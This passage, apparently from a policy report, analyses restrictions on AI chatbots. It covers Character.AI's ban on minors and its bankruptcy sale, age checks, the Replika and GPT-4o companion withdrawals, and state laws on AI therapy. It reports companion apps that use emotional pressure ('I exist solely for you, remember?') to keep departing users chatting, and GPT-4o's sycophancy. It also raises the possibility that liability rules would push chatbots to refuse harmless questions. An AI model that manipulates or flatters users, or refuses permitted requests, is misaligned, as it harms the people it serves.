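Suppose that 60 percent of teenagers had been truthful about their age and that a quarter of those then lied. Without checks, the leak share would be 55 percent, including 40 points from teenagers who had lied from the beginning. Checks that caught half of the teenagers posing as adults would reduce it to about 28 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the quality of the checks mattered more than the announcement.

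Most of the evidence on the age checks comes from the company's opponents. Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that the restriction covered only users who reported being under 18, and that children could easily return to open-ended chat by entering a fake birth date. In October the coalition of states still said users could get around it. But 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users complaining in 2026 about "invasive age verification", so by then the company was asking at least some people for more than a birth date. The checks may have improved after Kentucky sued, but neither account reports how often they caught minors.

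### Fewer users, longer sessions

If both totals are right, the service lost 8 million monthly users, or 40 percent, in about a year. The ban can explain only part of this loss. Even if all 2 million declared minors left, 6 million users registered as adults, a third of the adult total, must also have left. Some of them may have been teenagers whom the new checks caught.

Adults had other reasons to leave. According to 404 Media, the company had tightened usage limits for free users, added many advertisements and content filters, and replaced models that people liked with one that a user described as "lobotomized". Several Reddit forums, such as CharacterAIRevolution, were devoted to finding alternatives to the service or resisting its changes. These forums are evidence that some users were looking for a substitute, but they don't show how many found one or where they went. Dissatisfied people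 are the most likely to post, users who quit quietly leave no trace, and the forums do not separate minors from adults. Members were also complaining about many changes at once, and age verification was only one of them.

While the number of users fell, the reported average use rose from 80 minutes a day to about two hours. This could have happened without anyone chatting more. If half of the original 20 million users had spent 40 minutes a day and the other half 120, the average would have been 80. If 8 million of the lighter users then left, the average among the rest would be 107 minutes, and four-fifths of the total hours would remain. MacCoun and Martin described the same pattern for drugs.

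The two averages may not measure the same thing, though. Kentucky's complaint also cites a report that users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month with the chatbots in 2025. If all 20 million monthly users had chatted for 80 minutes every day, the monthly total would have been 48 billion minutes. The 80-minute average probably covers only people who opened the app on a given day, or a core of regular users, and the two-hour average may be defined differently again. The figures are better evidence that a committed minority spent a great deal of time on the service than that the typical monthly user did.

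### Heavy use and little payment

Colin Adams, chief executive by the time of the bankruptcy, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes them from 404 Media's reporting on the declaration. The totals for 2026 have been converted into monthly averages.

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
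|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

At $9.99 each, $2.8 million a month equals about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4 percent of an audience of 20 million. To close the gap in August 2026 with subscriptions alone, the company would have needed about 850,000 more subscribers, or 7 percent of its remaining users. Advertising did better. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that it grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, a period that includes the ban on minors' chat. That was still far too little to close the gap.

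Users may still have been willing to give up a lot to keep the service. Most had no reason to pay for something they could get free, and many teenagers have no bank card. The losses show that a company can fail to cover its costs even when its users spend hours on its product. Legal trouble added to the losses, and KQED reports that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

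This affects who would supply substitutes if a government restricted companion chatbots. An independent company that offers free, unlimited companionship to millions of people will probably lose money, so banning one such service should not lead to many similar ones. Large technology companies, however, can fund chatbots from advertising income or new investment. A teenager whom Character.AI turns away can open ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which is displacement rather than leakage.

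Small operators may also be able to profit by charging users. Character Technologies cut its computing bill partly by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, and a newcomer can do the same from the start. The company's computing cost in 2026 was about 58 cents a month per user. A heavy user who cost ten times as much would still cost less than a $10 monthly subscription, before wages and other expenses. A small operator could also spend less on the moderators and lawyers that a well-known company needs. Requiring payment would unintentionally keep out some minors.

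### The sale

The auction showed that investors still saw some value in the audience. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had offered $10 million in cash and was one day old when Character Technologies chose it as the initial bidder. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, a judge made Character Technologies reveal that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bid.

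On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing on December 7 and 8. The winning bid is worth less than $3 for each monthly user, and investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. But the bid was three times the opening offer, and another bidder is ready to buy if the deal fails.

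The buyer intends to keep the platform running and will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. Like the ban, this exclusion can only cover users whom the company has identified as minors. A 15-year-old who registered as 25 keeps the account and chat history they would have lost by registering truthfully, and becomes an adult customer of the new owner. Minors who learn of this have a reason to lie about their age on the next service they join.

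Forty-two attorneys general had opposed the sale on the proposed terms, which according to Hong did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit its use of users' information. Character Technologies responds that the deal is not a sale of data to a data buyer and that the new owner is committed to its safety and privacy standards. In October, the states had also warned that a purchaser could drop the ban on minors' chat at any time because it was the company's own policy.

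### How many young people use chatbots

Character.AI accounts for a small part of the demand. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group. The survey found that 65 percent had used AI in their free time. Among teenagers, 77 percent had, and 47 percent did so at least weekly. On days when they used AI, both teenagers and younger children spent about an hour with it.

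The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36 percent of 9-year-olds, 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. If the age limit worked, use would jump at 13, but it rose by 18 points between 11 and 13, about as much as between 9 and 11. The survey had only about 135 children for each year of age, so each figure could be off by about eight points, and the survey could have missed a small jump, but probably not a large one. Common Sense Media's research director concludes that age gating "doesn't appear to be working".

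The survey measures more than companionship, since a child who once asked a chatbot for a joke counts as a user. Most of these users did not seem attached to AI. Only 11 percent of the teenagers who used it enjoyed it "a lot", and 4 percent of all respondents named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, whereas 32 percent of teenagers chose YouTube. Common Sense Media suggests that many young people treat AI as a tool or feel ambivalent about it.

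These answers are hard to reconcile with two hours a day on Character.AI unless the strong demand comes from a minority. In that case, most teenagers would barely notice losing a companion chatbot, while a few would go to considerable trouble to keep one. A ban could remove most underage users and still fail to stop the group that first worried lawmakers.

### New York's rules on design

A New York law signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on October 28, 2026, regulates how companion chatbots behave towards minors. It takes effect on January 1. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" that a companion chatbot may not use with anyone under 18. They include suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, opinions or a relationship with the child. The law also forbids flattery, sexually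 explicit material and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can sue developers, and penalties can include damages, destruction of data and shutdown of the chatbot.

California took another route in September. Under its law, developers must evaluate how a chatbot could harm children, explain what they did to remove those dangers, and let an outside auditor check their work. Both laws are forms of channelling. Unlike Character.AI's ban, they also apply to every developer within their scope, which makes it harder for a teenager to escape a restriction by switching to a competitor.

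A rule on design may also make teenagers less inclined to lie about their age. Like the Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT, they will tend to evade a restriction only if the gain over the lawful alternative is worth the trouble. Suppose the adult version is worth $20 a month to a teenager and Stories is worth $4. Passing as an adult gains the teenager $16, so an age check that takes $10 worth of effort and risk to evade will not prevent it. If the lawful alternative is instead a chatbot with New York's limits, worth $14, the gain is only $6 and the same check works. If the teenager only has to type a false birth date, which takes perhaps $1 worth of effort and risk, the teenager lies in both cases. In this example, preventing evasion requires both a reasonable age check and a lawful product worth having.

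How far this applies to real teenagers depends on what they want from a companion. Those who mainly enjoy making up adventures with a fictional character would lose little under New York's rules. For those who want the character to claim to love them, the regulated version might be no better than Stories, in which case the law would drive as many of them to other services as a ban on chat would. Adults who have lost a particular companion often describe that kind of attachment.

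Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, notes that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A character that praises a child's drawing, for example, might be flattering the child or just being polite. Developers who fear a lawsuit may make chatbots for minors very dull or shut minors out, as Character Technologies did, and the law would then work as a prohibition in practice.

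### The dispute over age checks

Rules that treat minors differently require someone to find out who is a minor. The states in the Character.AI case want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to use age assurance that does not rely only on self-declared birth dates. The survey of 9- to 17-year-olds supports the second demand, because such birth dates have not kept young children off general chatbots. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, praised New York's law as stronger than any other American measure on children and AI, ABC News reported.

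A company also has a financial reason not to check users' ages too closely, because a user it believes to be an adult may see more advertisements, chat for longer and bring fewer legal duties. Colorado tried to address this with a 2024 amendment to its privacy law, which gives platforms extra duties when they know that a user is a minor or willfully disregard that fact.

The main objection to stricter age checks is that they collect more information from everyone, including adults, who have to prove that the restriction does not apply to them. Jain, who represents families suing the company, shares this privacy concern, so it is not limited to opponents of child-safety advocates. Character Technologies held private conversations, payment details and internal risk scores for some users, and its bankruptcy made all of this part of what it had to sell. Identity documents or face scans would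 be an especially sensitive addition unless the law required companies to delete them after confirming a user's age.

Age checks also make mistakes, and the number depends partly on how many adults they screen. On a service with 10 million adults and 2 million minors, a check that spots 90 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults would stop 1.8 million minors, miss 200,000, and stop 500,000 adults. More than a fifth of the people it stopped would therefore be entitled to use the service. Those adults would have to supply stronger proof of age, such as an identity document, or leave. A looser setting would stop far fewer adults but let more teenagers through, and the teenagers with the most to gain would presumably be the quickest to find a way past the check.

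## Adults who lost a companion: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2026

Character.AI's adult users kept their chats when the company shut minors out. Adults have lost companions too, usually because a company changed or retired a product for everyone. Much of the research covers two such cases. The maker of the companion app Replika removed sexual role-play in February 2023. OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT model GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back within days and retired it in February 2026. No law prohibited either product for adults.

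### Replika and the Italian order

The American company Luka runs Replika, which gives each user a single chatbot to treat as a friend, partner or mentor. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Basic conversation was free, but erotic role-play required a subscription, which cost $19.99 a month, or less on longer plans.

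On February 2, 2023, two months before it acted against ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), refers to press reports of tests on the app. The Garante later explained in another decision that the chatbot's replies posed concrete risks to minors and conflicted with the protection owed to vulnerable people. Luka had 20 days to comply and risked the same maximum fine as OpenAI later did.

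Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults in countries where no regulator had objected. OpenAI, by contrast, would later block only Italy. Replika companions that used to reciprocate now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let only users who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version of their companion.

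The Italian case continued after the dispute with users ended. In June 2023 the Garante told Luka to improve its privacy policy and age verification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, and Luka challenged the decision.

### Whether users grieved or were just annoyed

De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School and elsewhere tried to find out whether losing a companion differs from having a company worsen any other product people pay for. They first surveyed 101 Replika users, recruited from Reddit forums, about eight kinds of relationship. Participants rated how much they could count on the other party and how satisfied they were, and picked one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. Replika scored above a close friend on all three measures and below only a close family member.

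Next, 120 users imagined permanently losing Replika, a pet, a car and several other favourite things. Expected mourning averaged 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand on a 100-point scale. Expected disappointment was about 75 for both Replika and a favourite app, but users expected to mourn Replika more. Both samples came from fan communities, and Replika's chief executive helped post the second survey, so the respondents were probably much more attached than typical users.

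For the third study, researchers collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, and ran software that labels the emotion in a text. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before February 3 to 141 a day afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Many of the posts labeled positive were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the new filter. The share of posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent, or from 4 posts to 63, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. There was no similar shift in tone in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. But total posts per day quadrupled, so the forums may have attracted unhappy people who had previously kept quiet.

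Two of the researchers read a sample of 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, and judged that 65 expressed sadness and that 40 connected it to the total loss of the companion. De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for the user's underlying belief that the companion is no longer the same one, even though the app still works.

In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps read about an imaginary update. Mourning averaged 51 points when the update made the companion cold and uninterested, compared with 8 when nothing changed. When the company also let users go back to the old version, mourning after the cold update averaged 39, still well above the level with no change.

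In another experiment, 302 users considered updates that improved the app. Better language skills produced a mourning score of 21. An update that let the companion talk to thousands of people at once, and left it in love with over 600 of them, produced a score of 40, although participants agreed that it made the companion technically more capable. These reactions were to brief hypothetical scenarios, so they probably predict which changes people would mourn more better than they predict how strongly people would mourn.

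### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI had not sold it as a companion, but many people had come to rely on its warm manner. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users objected so strongly to losing the model that OpenAI restored it within days as an option for paying subscribers.

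According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This was a kind of channelling, since subscribers could keep GPT-4o but another model might take over when they most wanted it. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers kept it inside customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

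In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users had lost access the previous August. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers, which is still a small minority.

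### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave low use as one of its reasons. It also argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, with a better personality, more help with creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Retiring old models, it said, would let it focus on the ones most people use. These are ordinary reasons for ending a product, and 0.1 percent is a small audience to maintain a separate model for.

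The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user) or lawsuits, though both were probably relevant. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively agreeable, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Wu also quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. By the time OpenAI retired the model, families had sued the company over suicides and mental-health crises that they blamed on conversations with it. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a legal reason not to describe the retirement as the removal of a dangerous product, so its silence is weak evidence that safety played no part.

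If people loved GPT-4o because it was agreeable, their attachment may have been part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. But in a post collected in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Nobody has spent long enough comparing people who lost the model with similar people who kept it to know whether the attachment more often helped or harmed users.

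### What the protesters did next

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Wu analysed 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, using another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, then gradually declined.

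The protesters wrote little about alternatives. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 1,331 (2.3 percent) were mainly about moving to another model or service, or finding some other way to continue. In 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the writer argued that nothing else was equivalent. Protesters called for long-term preservation or independent use in only 976 posts, a category that includes calls to release GPT-4o as an open-weight model. OpenAI has never released its weights, so people who wanted to run a companion at home had to start with a different model.

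Lai also found relatively few stories of users moving their companion to another model, and attributes this to users seeing the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One person wrote of a chatbot named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." On this view, giving Rui's name and history to a Google model would produce an imitation. Protest was then the only way to get him back, and it had worked in August.

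Other sources describe people who did try to move their companions. Lai cites Jaime Banks's study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, in which some users "reincarnated" their companion on another service while others mourned a death. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, includes a user who knew of successful transfers to GPT-5 but thought it would be almost impossible to move their own companion. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion through Kindroid, a rival app.

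This evidence doesn't show what share of GPT-4o's users accepted the new model, left for a competitor or ran a model themselves. Like the Character.AI forums, the hashtag mostly attracted dissatisfied people and missed those who had happily switched. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2, but that includes millions of people who never cared which model answered them. Wu's classification is also provisional. So far, a human has checked only how it classified the reasons people gave, using 200 posts, and agreement was moderate.

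### Wanting a companion and wanting this companion

Many AI products offer company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. Someone looking for that relief can easily switch apps. But a user who wants one particular companion also values its manner and their shared history, which a rival app can copy only in part, if at all.

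Suppose a Replika subscriber pays $20 a month but would pay $30 for any decent companion and $70 for this one. The subscription is worth $50 a month more to them than its price. If Luka removes what made the companion special, the subscriber can switch to a $20 rival worth $30 to them, which reduces that surplus to $10. In the terms used for bans, the leak share is zero and displacement is complete, yet the subscriber has lost $40 a month in value. Someone who joined last week and values this companion at only $2 a month more than any other loses $2 a month.

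The $40 will probably shrink as the user gets used to the new companion or builds a history with it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the timing. It compiled 30 cases since 2023 in which a company changed or ended a companion, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons, and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. Right after a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent and the odds of suicidal language by about 11 percent. If 10 posts in 1,000 had contained suicidal language before, about 11 would afterwards. Stress then declined by a fraction of a percent a day. The study followed each forum for only 14 days. Except where users had lost access completely, it included only changes that had provoked documented complaints, which probably makes changes in general look worse than they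 are.

The type of change mattered more. When a change removed something people used to maintain the relationship, the odds of suicidal language rose 46 percent more than after other changes. That figure is very uncertain because there were only 19 cases, and estimates range from about 7 percent to a doubling of the odds. An app could stay online and still cause a serious loss, as Replika did. Loneliness also rose more where the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model.

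According to De Freitas, Replika users felt a stronger sense of loss when the app removed erotic role-play than ChatGPT users did when GPT-5 arrived. ChatGPT users in the same research ranked the assistant below every human relationship they had, which may explain the difference. Among users of both products, those who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were the most likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

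Luka's partial restoration separated the two kinds of demand by letting people resume existing relationships but not letting newcomers start the same kind. A regulator that wanted to phase out a type of companion could likewise close it to new users and let existing ones stay. That would avoid most of the grief, but it would also leave the most attached people with the product that worried the regulator.

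The company may also have caused some of their attachment. De Freitas describes an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when a user tried to leave, including lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, these tactics kept people chatting longer. A regulator could ban such messages without taking anyone's companion away, and some users might then find it easier to leave.

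## Medical advice and therapy: Illinois's ban and Utah's supervised pilots

People also ask chatbots about their symptoms, test results and anxieties. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, while Utah lets selected companies test AI in medicine under supervision. One of those companies is using it to renew prescriptions.

### How many people ask, and why

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT for health information and that health care accounted for over 5 percent of all messages, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Gizmodo's *More than 40 million people use ChatGPT daily for healthcare advice* cites a weekly figure from the same report of roughly 200 million, out of more than 800 million regular users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says the weekly figure had passed 300 million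 by July. If the company counted the same way both times, the number grew by half in about six months.

OpenAI sells health features, so it has an interest in reporting high usage. Independent surveys are smaller and ask different questions, but they also find that such use is common. In a 2024 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or support when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

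The January figures also imply that people ask on an average of 1.4 days a week. This comes from multiplying 40 million daily users by seven days and dividing by 200 million people. Character.AI, by contrast, had a committed minority who chatted for hours. A ban on health answers would inconvenience many people slightly and a few badly, since a single answer about a frightening symptom can matter a lot.

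More than half of the health users ask about symptoms, Gizmodo reports. Others want help with medical bills, spotting overcharges or appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay, and some diagnose themselves when they can't easily see a doctor. People also use ChatGPT where there is no hospital nearby and when clinics are closed, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). In Utah, all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions there, offers a free health chatbot that people can use anonymously, and charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. The chatbot is cheaper, faster and more private than seeing a doctor, and a ban on AI would not make doctors easier to reach.

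In the JED survey, young people who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. JED's head of research cautions that the data can't show whether AI worsened their mental health or whether troubled students seek it out. If they do seek it out, a ban would mostly affect people with a strong reason to look for a replacement.

### The Illinois law, clause by clause

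The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* passed unanimously and took effect as soon as it became law. Section 20(a) forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

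Section 20(b) limits how therapists may use AI. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. It may draft recommendations and treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. These limits do not cover psychiatrists, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

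Section 15 lets therapists use AI for supporting work such as scheduling, billing, keeping records and finding referrals, if they take full responsibility for it. Before a therapist uses AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice of the AI's purpose and specifically consent to its use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

Section 35 exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational material that does not purport to offer therapy. There is no exemption for a chatbot that has succeeded in a clinical trial or received federal approval.

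The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the law and can investigate any suspected violation (IDFPR, 2025). After a hearing, it can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Clients face no penalty. The Act does not specify whether offering a banned chatbot counts as one violation or as a new violation in every conversation. A large company could easily absorb a single $10,000 fine, but a fine for each conversation could ruin it.

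### The same conversation without the label

A person in Illinois can still describe a panic attack to ChatGPT and ask how to cope with the next one, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant and section 20(a) targets services that companies provide or advertise as therapy. The exemption for self-help material gives general chatbots another defence, although a court might doubt that a conversational chatbot counts as "material". A strict regulator could still argue that a chatbot that regularly counsels distressed people provides a service to improve their mental health, whatever its maker calls it. That reading would cover almost every popular chatbot, and the department would have to police private conversations on services that people use for many other purposes.

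Illinois's law restricts supervised AI more than unsupervised AI. A therapist there may not give a client a chatbot to talk to between sessions, even if the therapist reads every transcript, but the client can still talk to a general chatbot without any clinician seeing what it says.

Still, a ban on the label does some good even if people keep confiding in ChatGPT. People may trust a product called a therapist more than they should, or put off seeing a human therapist because of it. A health insurer might replace therapists with cheap software if the law let it call the software therapy. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers welcomed the Act as protection for the public and the profession.

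Whether the ban also reduces harm to users depends on how harmful the banned products are compared with what people use instead. In a hypothetical example, 100 people in Illinois discuss their mental health with AI, 20 of them through apps sold as therapy and 80 through general assistants. When the ban closes the apps, 15 of the 20 switch to a general assistant and five stop. The leak share for the apps is zero, but 95 of the 100 people still have the same kind of conversation. If each user of a general assistant suffers one unit of harm, total harm is 95 after the ban, compared with 80 plus 20 times the harm per app user before it. The ban therefore helps only if the apps were more than three-quarters as harmful as general assistants. An app with a safety team and a crisis protocol might well fall below that level, while a careless one would not.

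OpenAI's totals are not broken down by state, so nobody can work out the real figure for Illinois from them. That would require counting mental-health conversations with AI there before and after August 2025, preferably alongside a similar state without a ban. The Act does not require anyone to collect this data.

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a dedicated health space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and data from wearable devices, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026). Among early testers, more than 70 percent of health conversations still took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, such as when people asked about allergies while planning dinner. A law that closed only the health space would have missed most of these conversations, even if nobody had tried to get around it.

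### Laws in other states

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect a month before the Illinois law, also focuses on how companies present their products. It bars them from representing that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. California's Assembly Bill 489 (2025) covers medicine more broadly and forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. A general chatbot that describes itself accurately can comply with both laws and still answer the same questions.

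New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced, would regulate the advice itself by making a chatbot's owner liable for damage caused by a substantive response that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it, in medicine, law and several other professions. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not remove the liability. This would close the gap in the Illinois law but create a serious problem, because someone would have to decide when information about a drug becomes advice to take it. A cautious company would probably make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions. People with the most urgent questions could then turn to a foreign service or an open-weight model, where the threat of a New York lawsuit would have little effect.

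Utah's House Bill 452 (2025) is a form of channelling. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, restricts advertising within conversations and, with some exceptions, bars companies from selling what users tell them. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state and follows it gains a defence against a charge of practising without a licence. The law covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, as well as those whose makers promise it, so a company can't always avoid it by removing the word "therapy" from its advertisements. The law probably doesn't cover most general assistants.

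### Do these chatbots help?

Two randomised trials offer evidence on what people lose or gain when a state restricts such products. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to identify a likely condition and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

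Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People working with the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the group without the models. Participants often left out important details and didn't always use the model's correct suggestions.

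This makes it hard to judge a health chatbot by its test scores. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to difficult health tasks. The company also says its newer models are better at asking for missing context, the skill most likely to close the Oxford gap. But a benchmark can't show whether a worried person at home will answer the chatbot's questions correctly or follow its advice. The Oxford models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may be quite different today. Given the comparison with search engines, people in these scenarios would have done about as well if a state had removed the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested.

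The evidence for therapy is more favourable, though it concerns a specialised product. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, Dartmouth College, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 used Therabot for four weeks while 104 waited for access. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The other two groups also improved more than their controls.

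Researchers monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in if a response was unsafe or a participant was in danger. People who confide in a general chatbot don't have that protection, so the trial isn't evidence that ChatGPT treats depression. The trial also compared Therabot with waiting, which is what many people who can't find a therapist do, and left open whether it works as well as a human therapist. Section 20(a) would bar a company from offering Therabot to the public in Illinois, while a general chatbot without such a trial could remain available.

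### Health products and the federal regulator

On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began offering Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT can then use in any conversation with their permission. OpenAI says it does not use the connected records to train its main models or to target advertisements. It describes the product as supporting medical care, and tells users to check important information and discuss decisions with a professional.

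That wording probably matters under federal law too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company that says its chatbot explains lab results has a better chance of avoiding regulation than one that says its chatbot diagnoses disease.

In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026), of the mental health app company Veisund, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as of September, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen adds that nothing public followed a meeting of FDA advisers on the subject in November 2025, but this overlooks a broader discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the FDA (2026) published on August 18, 2026. The agency asked for comments on how to assess these devices' risks,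 evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that explains a test result to a patient would score low on independence, while one that orders treatment would score high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure but insists that "device" should exclude software that does not meet the legal definition. That condition would keep many general assistants out of the system. The lobby's members include device makers and AI developers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. So far it has asked questions about generative AI but made no new rules for it.

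### Utah's prescription pilot

Prescription law is harder for patients to get around than Illinois's ban, because a pharmacist must see a valid prescription before dispensing the medicine. This gives Utah a point of control that Illinois lacks. The state can decide which AI systems may issue prescriptions, so a patient can't get medicine with one written by a general chatbot.

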